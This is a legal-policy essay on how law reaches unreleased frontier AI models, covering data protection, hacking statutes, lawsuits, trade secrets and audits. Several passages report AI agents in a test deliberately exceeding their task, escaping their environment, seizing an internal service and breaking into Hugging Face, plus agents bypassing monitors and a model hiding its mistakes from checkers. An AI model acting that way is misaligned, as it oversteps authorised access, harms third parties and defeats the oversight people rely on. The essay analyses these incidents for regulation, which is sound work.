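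When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, she said there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* quotes her and agrees, but argues that existing laws may be inadequate, especially criminal law, which usually depends on a person's state of mind.

### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost anything a company does with information about identifiable people, including collecting it, storing it and training a model on it. The company needs a legal basis before it starts. Developers can't ask everyone whose name appears on a web page for consent, so they mostly rely on "legitimate interests". A developer using this basis must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the people concerned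 do not outweigh that interest.

A regulator has used these rules to delay the start of training. In 2024 Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would train its models on their public posts. The Irish Data Protection Commission asked Meta to wait, and Meta paused the plan that June. It started training about a year later, after a court in Cologne refused to block it. The regulator could act early because Meta had to tell its users about the plan. A developer that collects text from the open web has no list of the people who wrote it, and may only have to publish a general notice.

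The Irish commission also asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, for guidance on AI models. In Opinion 28/2024, the board said that trained models are not always anonymous. A model qualifies only if there is an insignificant chance that somebody will extract personal data from it, deliberately or by accident. The board accepted that regulators might reach different conclusions about an internal model that only employees can use and a public one that anybody can attack. As in copyright, keeping the model private may strengthen the developer's position.

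If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, regulators can fine the developer, order it to delete the data, or even order it to delete the model if that is proportionate. Under the opinion, the developer can keep such a model by making it truly anonymous. The GDPR then no longer applies to the model's later operation, though regulators can still penalise the training.

The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU mainly when the company offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. An American developer that trained a model in Texas for its own engineers could argue that the training was unrelated to anything it offered in Europe.

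The United States has no general federal equivalent, but the FTC enforces a broad ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and has used it to make companies delete models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app company that had allegedly misled customers about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the models it had built from customers' photos. In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of letting staff watch private videos and of training algorithms on customers' videos without consent. Ring had to delete models derived from the videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

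The FTC's cases against Everalbum and Ring were about how the companies had obtained and used data, so the agency could seek the same kind of deletion order for a model that only employees use. Losing a frontier model would hurt a developer far more than the $1 million maximum penalty under California's SB 53. But both companies agreed to their orders, so no court decided whether the FTC could force deletion on a company that resisted.

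Neither the GDPR nor these orders depend on how dangerous a model is. A developer could use no personal data and still train a model that breaks into other companies' computers.

### Who intended the break-in?

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. A person commits its most relevant offence by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. OpenAI's agents accessed Hugging Face's servers and took private data. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that reports on the incident "would read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee", according to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026).

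The difficulty is the word "intentionally". According to a Just Security guide, criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind. In this case the agents performed the act, but it is hard to find anyone who had that state of mind.

The agents are one candidate, since some wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried it out anyway. But a model is not a legal person, so a prosecutor cannot charge it. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* also rejects using the model's intention to convict someone else, because that would treat the model as a person.

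No OpenAI employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face. CyberScoop reports that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff did not connect their test to the break-in until about a week after it had ended.

OpenAI could be prosecuted as a company, because American law attributes to a company the crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, but an employee must have committed a crime. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew, though combined knowledge doesn't establish intent. Even the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) offenses that cover reckless or accidental damage require intentional access.

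Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told CyberScoop that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thought only the first company to have such an incident could claim ignorance, because after several hacks developers know what their agents can do. His argument has some force against OpenAI even for July, since the company had already seen agents reach the internet and take over an internal service before it restarted the tests. But a company can know that its agents might escape without knowing that they would break into another company, let alone intending it.

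The CFAA also lets victims sue for compensation, but they must prove the same intention. The statute expressly bars claims for negligent software design.

*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no prosecutor had filed criminal charges by mid-October. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". The UK has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent, and asks whether carelessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should be a crime.

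### A civil case under California's hacking law

California's computer crime law is a little easier to apply, because it covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to. On September 29, 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on this basis. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

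LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. In lawsuits over harm from AI, the section bars defendants that developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes OpenAI's most obvious excuse, but it does not establish that OpenAI knew about the access, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

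LASST's other problem is that it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private claimant to show an injury of its own, and the agents attacked Hugging Face. LASST argues that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief officials and the public about the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance. LASST is seeking court orders against further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

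### Negligence and strict liability

In a negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm of a kind the law compensates. The claimant does not have to show intent. No one needs to have bought anything from the defendant either, so a claim can involve a model that is not on sale.

Hugging Face would have a good case on most of these points. A company that runs hacking agents can foresee that strangers may suffer if the agents get out, and OpenAI had repeated warnings from May onwards. It restarted the tests only two days after taking a compromised internal service offline in July. On causation, Hugging Face could cite OpenAI's own finding that its current monitor would have raised the alarm before the break-in. A court could weigh the cost of such monitoring against the danger of going without it. (California's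 rules of evidence do not let a claimant prove negligence from precautions that a defendant took only afterwards, so Hugging Face would need to show that similar monitoring was a reasonable choice in July.)

Lawfare noted that OpenAI's first disclosure did not describe the failure as negligence or as a badly configured test environment. OpenAI's August report went much further in admitting missed signals, and a claimant would rely heavily on it. Without that report, Hugging Face would have had to sue to get the records.

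Recovering damages would be harder, because California courts usually refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost income because of the Aliso Canyon gas leak, since the leak had not damaged their property. Hugging Face could argue that the agents interfered with its machines, but OpenAI would probably respond that investigation costs are a purely financial loss.

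Ilia Kolochenko, a data protection lawyer, expects the operator of an AI agent to be liable for what the agent does. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports his view but describes a lawsuit by Hugging Face as unlikely, because the two companies had praised each other for a fortnight after the incident. Hugging Face had not sued by early October, and no settlement is publicly known. Tyler Whitmer, the founder of LASST, spoke of "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. Hugging Face's platform depends on AI developers, so it may well prefer their cooperation to damages.

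Strict liability would spare the claimant from proving carelessness, but neither of its two main forms suits private training and internal agents well. Product liability covers products that reach the market or come into use. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to software, including AI, that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. A developer escapes liability by proving that it did neither. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. American courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, usually when a serious risk of physical harm remains even if everyone is careful. Frontier training might meet that test one day, but the July attack injured nobody and better precautions could have prevented it.

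Liability also deters less when the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. A developer facing a loss that large would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to prevent the loss.

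### California's case against OpenAI

Several state attorneys general began inquiries after the attack. Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*), and Delaware later issued one too (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). A coalition of 15 states led by the Iowa Attorney General asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the kind of test that led to the hack.

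The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", not the act of a "rogue" AI, on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint centres on OpenAI's private conduct, objecting that OpenAI builds safeguards into its public models but removes them while training and experimenting.

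California claims, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public. OpenAI had described its testing as strictly controlled and constantly supervised, and the attorney general alleges that it broke its own policies. OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This claim could make voluntary safety promises legally enforceable, including promises about models nobody outside the company can use. It would be much weaker against a developer that had made no such promises.

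The state's other claim is public nuisance, a doctrine against interfering with rights that a whole community shares. The attorney general argues that people who use internet-connected computers should not have to pay for protection against AI companies' experiments. A court can order a defendant to end a nuisance, so this claim addresses future conduct more directly than a damages claim does. OpenAI could answer that the July attack mainly harmed one company, and that a risk to everyone else is not yet an interference with their rights. The other incidents in the complaint, which include access to a foreign government's health data, make that answer less persuasive.

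The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be much larger if the judge counted each customer who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation, but the order would matter more to OpenAI than either sum.

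OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state has not yet had to prove its allegations at trial.

Florida has tried to extend a lawsuit over a released product to cover model development. It sued OpenAI in June over harm from ChatGPT, with claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. In September it asked the court in the same case to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, Bot Mutiny reports.

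### The suit to halt frontier development

Four non-profits, Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). LASST's Whitmer is one of the non-profits' lawyers.

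The suit relies on the same Unfair Competition Law as the cases against OpenAI. The practices it challenges as unlawful include recursive self-improvement and developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026)). A developer can do both without releasing anything, so this suit targets private training and internal use more directly than any other case discussed here.

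Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. The complaint cites the statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". It alleges that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems and carry on regardless. The leaders' statements help show that the companies could foresee harm, but they are weaker evidence that any particular training run is unlawful, because estimates of the distant future don't identify a legal rule that a company is breaking today.

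The claimants must also show that they themselves lost money or property. Even if they can, California judges may decline a case under this law when it would require them to settle complex economic policy, as halting five companies' research would. The suit therefore looks much less likely to succeed than the attorney general's narrower one. As of November 13, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled.

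### Possessing a forbidden model

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool "made or adapted" to generate images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition of a tool includes information in electronic form, which should cover a model's weights, so someone could commit the offence by keeping such a model on a laptop and never sharing it. Ministers decide when many of the Act's provisions take effect, and the offence cannot apply to anything a person did before it came into force.

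The words "made or adapted" limit the offence to people who build or retrain a model for this purpose. A general image model is not covered merely because a user could misuse it. A similar offence for models that help to build biological weapons would not cover most frontier models, because their developers don't make them for that purpose.

Existing UK law had also discouraged developers from testing whether their models could produce indecent images of children, because making such an image is a crime and a test might produce one. In November 2025 the government proposed allowing, but not requiring, approved AI developers and child protection organisations to run these tests.

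Before a company uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, the GDPR requires it to assess that risk in writing. If the company can't reduce the risk enough, it must consult the regulator before it starts, and the regulator normally has up to eight weeks to reply. A frontier developer could therefore have to submit a training plan to a public authority before training begins.

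But the assessment concerns the use of personal data, so a developer could do it thoroughly without asking whether its agents can get out of a test environment. Negligence law gives developers a reason to ask, because a company that ignored an obvious danger may have to pay for the resulting harm, but a court will usually consider the question only after the harm has occurred.

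## Does trade secret law keep regulators from seeing inside?

Trade secret law does not stop regulators from examining an AI company's private work. It protects developers against thieves, spies and disloyal employees, but gives them no general right to withhold information from a government that has legal authority to request it. The US Constitution adds some limits, mostly on publishing a company's secrets and searching its premises. For unreleased models, the larger obstacle is that officials can't ask about a model if they don't know it exists.

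### What counts as a trade secret

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an American company can sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) section counts almost any business, scientific or technical information as a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, adds that facts an employee has merely memorised can still be trade secrets.

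The weights of an unreleased model easily qualify as trade secrets, because a rival with a copy could run the model without paying to train it, and because developers encrypt the weights and restrict access to them. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download gives up this protection. Training methods can qualify too, including failed ones, because a competitor that knows what doesn't work can avoid spending money on trying it.

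Test results are less certain to qualify as trade secrets. Detailed scores might show a rival which training choices worked. The mere fact that a model broke out of its test environment may embarrass the developer but be of little use to a competitor, and information does not qualify as a trade secret just because it is embarrassing.

The law forbids "misappropriation", which means acquiring a secret by improper means such as theft, bribery or espionage, or using or disclosing it in breach of a duty. A rival that works out the same training method independently does not break this law. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

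Criminal penalties are heavier when the crime would benefit a foreign government. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions set a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison for stealing a trade secret for a foreign government or knowingly possessing a stolen one for its benefit.

Under section 1833(a)(1), the same chapter of the code does not prohibit "any otherwise lawful activity" by a federal, state or local government body. The activity must be otherwise lawful, so a regulator still needs another statute that entitles it to the information. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments but gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand weights, so a developer could refuse to hand them over whether or not they are secret. The EU's trade secrets directive likewise preserves rules that require companies to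 disclose information to public authorities.

### When disclosure becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The leading case on secrets that companies give to regulators is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to register them with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit health, safety and environmental data, which had cost it more than $23.6 million to develop. Congress had let the agency publish much of this data and use it when judging competitors' applications. Monsanto argued that this took its property.

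The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the government had taken them depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data:

- Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide statute did not say whether the agency could disclose safety data. Without an express promise, a company in a heavily regulated industry could not count on secrecy, so disclosure was not a taking.
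- From then until September 30, 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company had designated as trade secrets. Breaking that guarantee could be a taking.
- From October 1, 1978, the statute openly allowed disclosure. A company that still chose to apply for registration had accepted the terms.

Even if a taking had occurred, Monsanto's remedy was compensation, so the lower court was wrong to block the programme. Suppose a state promised in 2027 to keep reports on internal models confidential, then changed its law in 2030 and published all the reports, old and new. Developers could seek compensation for trade secrets in the older reports, but would have a much weaker claim over those they submitted under the new rule. Legislators should therefore be careful not to promise more secrecy than they intend to maintain.

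Part of the Court's reasoning fits unreleased models poorly. The Court said Monsanto submitted data voluntarily in exchange for the economic advantages of registration, but a developer that never sells a model gets no similar benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend this argument to raisin growers because it distinguished permission to sell dangerous pesticides from the ordinary right to sell a healthy snack. An AI model that can break into computer networks seems closer to the pesticide, but the developer of an internal model isn't asking for permission to sell it.

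Legislators could create an exchange by requiring a licence for private training or use. They could also avoid most of the problem by requiring regulators to keep the information confidential. In *Monsanto*, the Court reasoned that a trade secret's value lies in the competitive advantage of exclusive access, which the owner loses when others see or use the secret. If an official reads a test report and keeps it confidential, the developer keeps its advantage over its rivals.

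### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 goes further than confidential reporting by requiring developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train generative AI systems. The law lists 12 topics, including where the data came from, how many data points it contains, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now called SpaceXAI), sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes a filing in which the company called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap.

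On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. But according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he found that xAI had not identified its own secrets specifically enough, for example by explaining how its data-cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes that he found the takings claim unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled", which leaves room for a better-pleaded claim.

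A better version of xAI's challenge would still face a practical difficulty. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted very general summaries of their training data. If California accepts those as sufficient, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to reveal anything valuable. The law also covers models released since January 2022, before it was enacted, which helps xAI somewhat because the company could not have known about the duty when it developed its earlier models.

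xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the result may depend on which of three tests a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the usual test when a law dictates what someone must say, the government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Commercial speech gets an intermediate test, which asks whether the law directly advances a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test, from a case called *Zauderer*, allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome.

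Bernal chose the intermediate test. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare AI products, but he doubted that *Zauderer* applied to cases that don't involve misleading advertising. He warned that xAI might still win on this claim.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard arguments on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28 and developers still had to publish their summaries, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, but legal experts told Transformer, in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, that a broad ruling could endanger transparency laws across the country. In its brief on the appeal,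 described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the free-speech organisation argues for a relaxed test when a law helps accurate information about products reach the public.

AB 2013 does not cover a model that only employees use, because its disclosure duty begins when a developer offers a system to the public. If an internal model generated training data for a public one, the developer would have to disclose the use of synthetic data in the public model's training data summary, but the summary might reveal little about the internal model.

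The free-speech argument could be stronger against a law that made developers publish facts about internal models. Bernal applied the intermediate test because the disclosures help customers compare products. Customers can't buy internal models, so the state would have to find another connection to commerce or risk strict scrutiny.

Requiring confidential reports is legally safer than requiring public ones, but courts can still block it. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that required online businesses to assess the risks their services posed to children and give the assessments to the Attorney General in confidence. The judges treated the assessments as compelled speech because companies had to "opine on" harmful content.

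SB 53's confidential summaries may be easier to defend, because they cover assessments developers have already made and concern computer systems more than other people's speech. Arnold and Llerena's proposal to set minimum requirements for assessments would make the summaries more useful, but a developer could object that the state was dictating opinions. Legislators could reduce that risk by asking for facts, such as which tests the company ran, what scores the model got and which safeguards were switched off.

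### Searches and demands for documents

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with an Idaho contractor who had turned away a workplace safety inspector because the inspector had no warrant. An agency can get such a warrant fairly easily by showing that it chose the business under a reasonable inspection plan, even if it has no evidence that the owner has broken the law.

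Inspectors do not need a warrant in "closely regulated" industries, but in 2015 the Supreme Court counted only four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. A court is unlikely to add AI development while most developers need no licence. An official would therefore usually need the company's consent or a warrant to inspect a data centre unannounced, as well as a statute authorising the inspection.

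Agencies more often demand documents through a subpoena, which a company can challenge in court before it complies. The company can object that the request is too vague or burdensome. It can rarely defeat the request just because the documents contain trade secrets, but it can ask for those secrets to be kept out of the public record.

### How statutes protect what regulators learn

SB 53 lets a developer black out parts of its published safety framework and transparency reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The confidential summaries of internal-use assessments are exempt from California's public records law, so a competitor or journalist can't obtain them by filing a request.

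Sokhansanj calls these provisions a safety valve that reduces the risk of takings claims, though they may weaken transparency. Their weakness is that the developer decides what to redact. The public sees only the company's explanation, so someone with access to the full document has to check whether the redactions were justified.

The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. In *Monsanto*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act does not guarantee confidentiality, because another law can authorise disclosure. A developer that wants firm protection needs a specific promise of confidentiality in the statute under which it submits the information.

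Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, that they obtain under the Act. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risks and exercise their powers. They must protect that data with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it when they no longer need it. Alongside these confidentiality rules, the Act lets the Commission seek access to a general-purpose model, including its source code.

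Strict confidentiality rules can also keep information from officials who could use it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict what agencies may share from companies' assessments of internal use. The federal government has more expertise in national security, so a report about an alarming internal model is less useful if it stays in a state office in Illinois. Article 78(5) offers one solution by allowing EU authorities to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable agreements. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that American states share these reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already operate.

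### Asking about a model nobody has mentioned

These protections make it easier for a developer to answer a regulator's questions, but the regulator has to know what to ask.

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials lack the authority to demand the facts that would establish that authority. American subpoena law offers a partial way out. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), newspaper companies refused to give their records to a federal agency, arguing that the wage law it enforced did not apply to them. The Supreme Court held that the agency could demand the records to find out whether it did. If legislators gave an AI regulator similar powers, it could require every large developer to list the models it had trained with more than 10^26 operations, without first proving that any particular model existed.

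That would still miss companies the regulator had never heard of, and some answers would be incomplete. Information can also arrive too late. California's investigators learned how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents only after the attack on Hugging Face.

Incident reports have a similar limit. Kwon and Casper note that these reports reveal failures but not the ordinary operations that preceded them. An official who reads that an agent bypassed a monitor can't tell whether this was rare or routine.

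### Comparing the ways to find out

Regulators can learn about internal models from the company, from its employees, from outsiders with access, or by examining the models themselves. The table compares what each method reveals and how the information could be wrong.

| Method | What officials learn | How the information could be false or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Which companies are covered, and which models exist if the form asks | A company fails to register or leaves out a model |
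| Periodic risk reports | The company's account of its models' abilities, risks and safeguards | The company tests weakly or omits bad results |
| Whistleblowers | Problems the company has not reported | An employee misunderstands an event or sees only part of it |
| Outside auditors | Whether records support the company's claims | The company limits access, or the auditor wants to keep a client |
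| Direct access | How a model performs in the government's own tests | The company supplies a different version, or the model behaves differently under test |

Registration does the most to solve the circular problem while requiring the least disclosure. New York and Illinois ask only for details about the company, but a form could also ask for each model's approximate training compute and the date staff began using it. A rival would learn little from this information even if it leaked. Leaving a model off the form would also be a clear violation, whereas officials might argue for months over whether a risk assessment was misleading.

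Risk reports contain much more information, but the company writes them. In a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Maheshwari and colleagues propose a common format that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice. A developer would write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that the model was safe to use. To keep the work manageable, the report could generally focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model. Developers would share indicators of insider threats, such as how easily an employee could misuse the model, mainly with regulators and in confidence.

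A common format helps officials notice omissions, because they can compare companies' answers, but they can't tell from the format whether the answers are true. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring companies to provide the underlying test data and methods as well as summaries. They also list possible penalties for breaking the rules, including fines that rise with revenue, a ban on releasing models until the company's internal use complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. Personal liability would apply even at a company with nothing to release.

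Officials may need help from someone inside the company to detect a false report. Under section 1833(b) of the federal trade secrets law, an individual can't be held liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements, or they can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee they failed to notify.

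The immunity covers reports of suspected legal violations, which leaves an important gap for unreleased models. Suppose an engineer discovers that an internal model has been hiding its mistakes from the staff who check its work. This may be dangerous but legal, in which case the engineer could not rely on the immunity when sending the details to a regulator. The immunity also does not protect someone who breaks into files they had no right to open.

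SB 53 partly fills this gap. It bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, with monthly updates on the investigation. But the protection applies only to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer in the example might not qualify if they worked on data storage. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protection, according to Kwon and Casper.

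Auditors can look for problems that no employee has reported. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for such work. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At higher levels, auditors get deeper access and rely less on the company's statements. At level 4, they verify its claims continuously, using methods designed to withstand deliberate deception. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones, and calls for more research to make the top two levels possible.

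The scale is useful because "audited" can mean very different things. METR and Redwood Research's brief review of the Hugging Face attack was closer to the bottom of the scale than the top. But even limited access can expose errors, as METR showed when it later found unmonitored training runs at OpenAI.

Auditors also need to be independent. Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, as the signatories of the White House Accord will. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the company's misleading accounts and also earned large consulting fees from it. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors or paying them from a levy on the industry.

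Direct access lets officials run their own tests, but they have to know which version of a model they are testing. A developer could supply an older checkpoint or one with more safeguards than the version its engineers use. An auditor could check for this by comparing the version officials receive with the company's internal records. The methods therefore work better together, because a register shows that a model exists, a report describes it, and an auditor or a test can check the description.

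In Carnegie's report on SB 53, Ziosi and others describe the law's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safeguards and government bodies check their claims. For internal use, California has so far relied much more on trust than on verification. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in SB 53 or the RAISE Act for checking whether companies' summaries match what happens inside the companies.

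### The cost of leaks and the cost of secrecy

Developers have good reason to worry about whether regulators can keep their secrets safe. Hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system in 2016 and traded on companies' unpublished results. An AI regulator that stored model weights would give foreign spies a second place to steal them, probably with weaker security than the developer's. Written reports can also be dangerous if they explain how a model found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

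Many of these leaks are avoidable because regulators rarely need to keep the most valuable material. They can test a model on the developer's computers and take away only the results. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that secure facilities and expert staff are hard to put in place, but banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators have managed it.

American banks and nuclear plants show inspectors confidential information without having to disclose it to competitors. Bank examiners read confidential loan files and internal risk models, and some work full-time inside the largest banks. The law keeps the examiners' findings secret, and a bank generally can't publish them without permission. At nuclear plants, resident inspectors can see security arrangements that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withholds from the public.

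Confidential supervision prevents outsiders from seeing whether the regulator is doing its job. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and depositors had known nothing about them. The Federal Reserve later concluded that its staff had not acted forcefully enough. An AI agency could likewise receive alarming reports about an internal model for months and do nothing. If the agency published how many warnings it had issued and how many were still unresolved, outsiders could detect some of that inaction without learning how any model works.

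Banks and nuclear plants also need a licence to operate, while AI developers generally don't need one to use an unreleased model internally. This difference matters more than secrecy, because a company that needs a licence can lose its business if it shuts out its inspectors.

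## What could trigger legal duties before release?

Legal duties for an unreleased model could begin when its training uses a certain amount of computing power, when a test reveals a dangerous ability, when the model starts a certain kind of work, or when the company has run it for long enough. They could also depend on the developer's size. A company could find a way around each of these triggers. The most workable rule probably combines two of them, so that whether the law covers a company depends on its size, and its duties for a particular model begin when it first uses that model internally.

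### Five possible triggers

Most existing laws and bills base their thresholds on the number of operations used in training. An auditor can check the figure a developer reports against data-centre records. But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this number is becoming a worse guide to danger. Its example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Models of this type do better when they use more computing power to answer each question, and the training total doesn't include that power.

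Companies can also dispute what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing power that another model used to write training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Suppose a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations discovers a much more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a successor with 5 × 10^25 operations. The successor might be more capable, but the law wouldn't cover it unless legislators had decided to include the computing power used to train the first model.

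A tested capability is a more direct sign of danger. Kwon and Casper suggest duties could begin when tests show sophisticated deception, autonomous work beyond set limits, or advanced skill in biology or chemistry. The developer runs most of these tests, so officials would have to repeat them or send an auditor. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this trigger gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. The duties may also start late, because such abilities can appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

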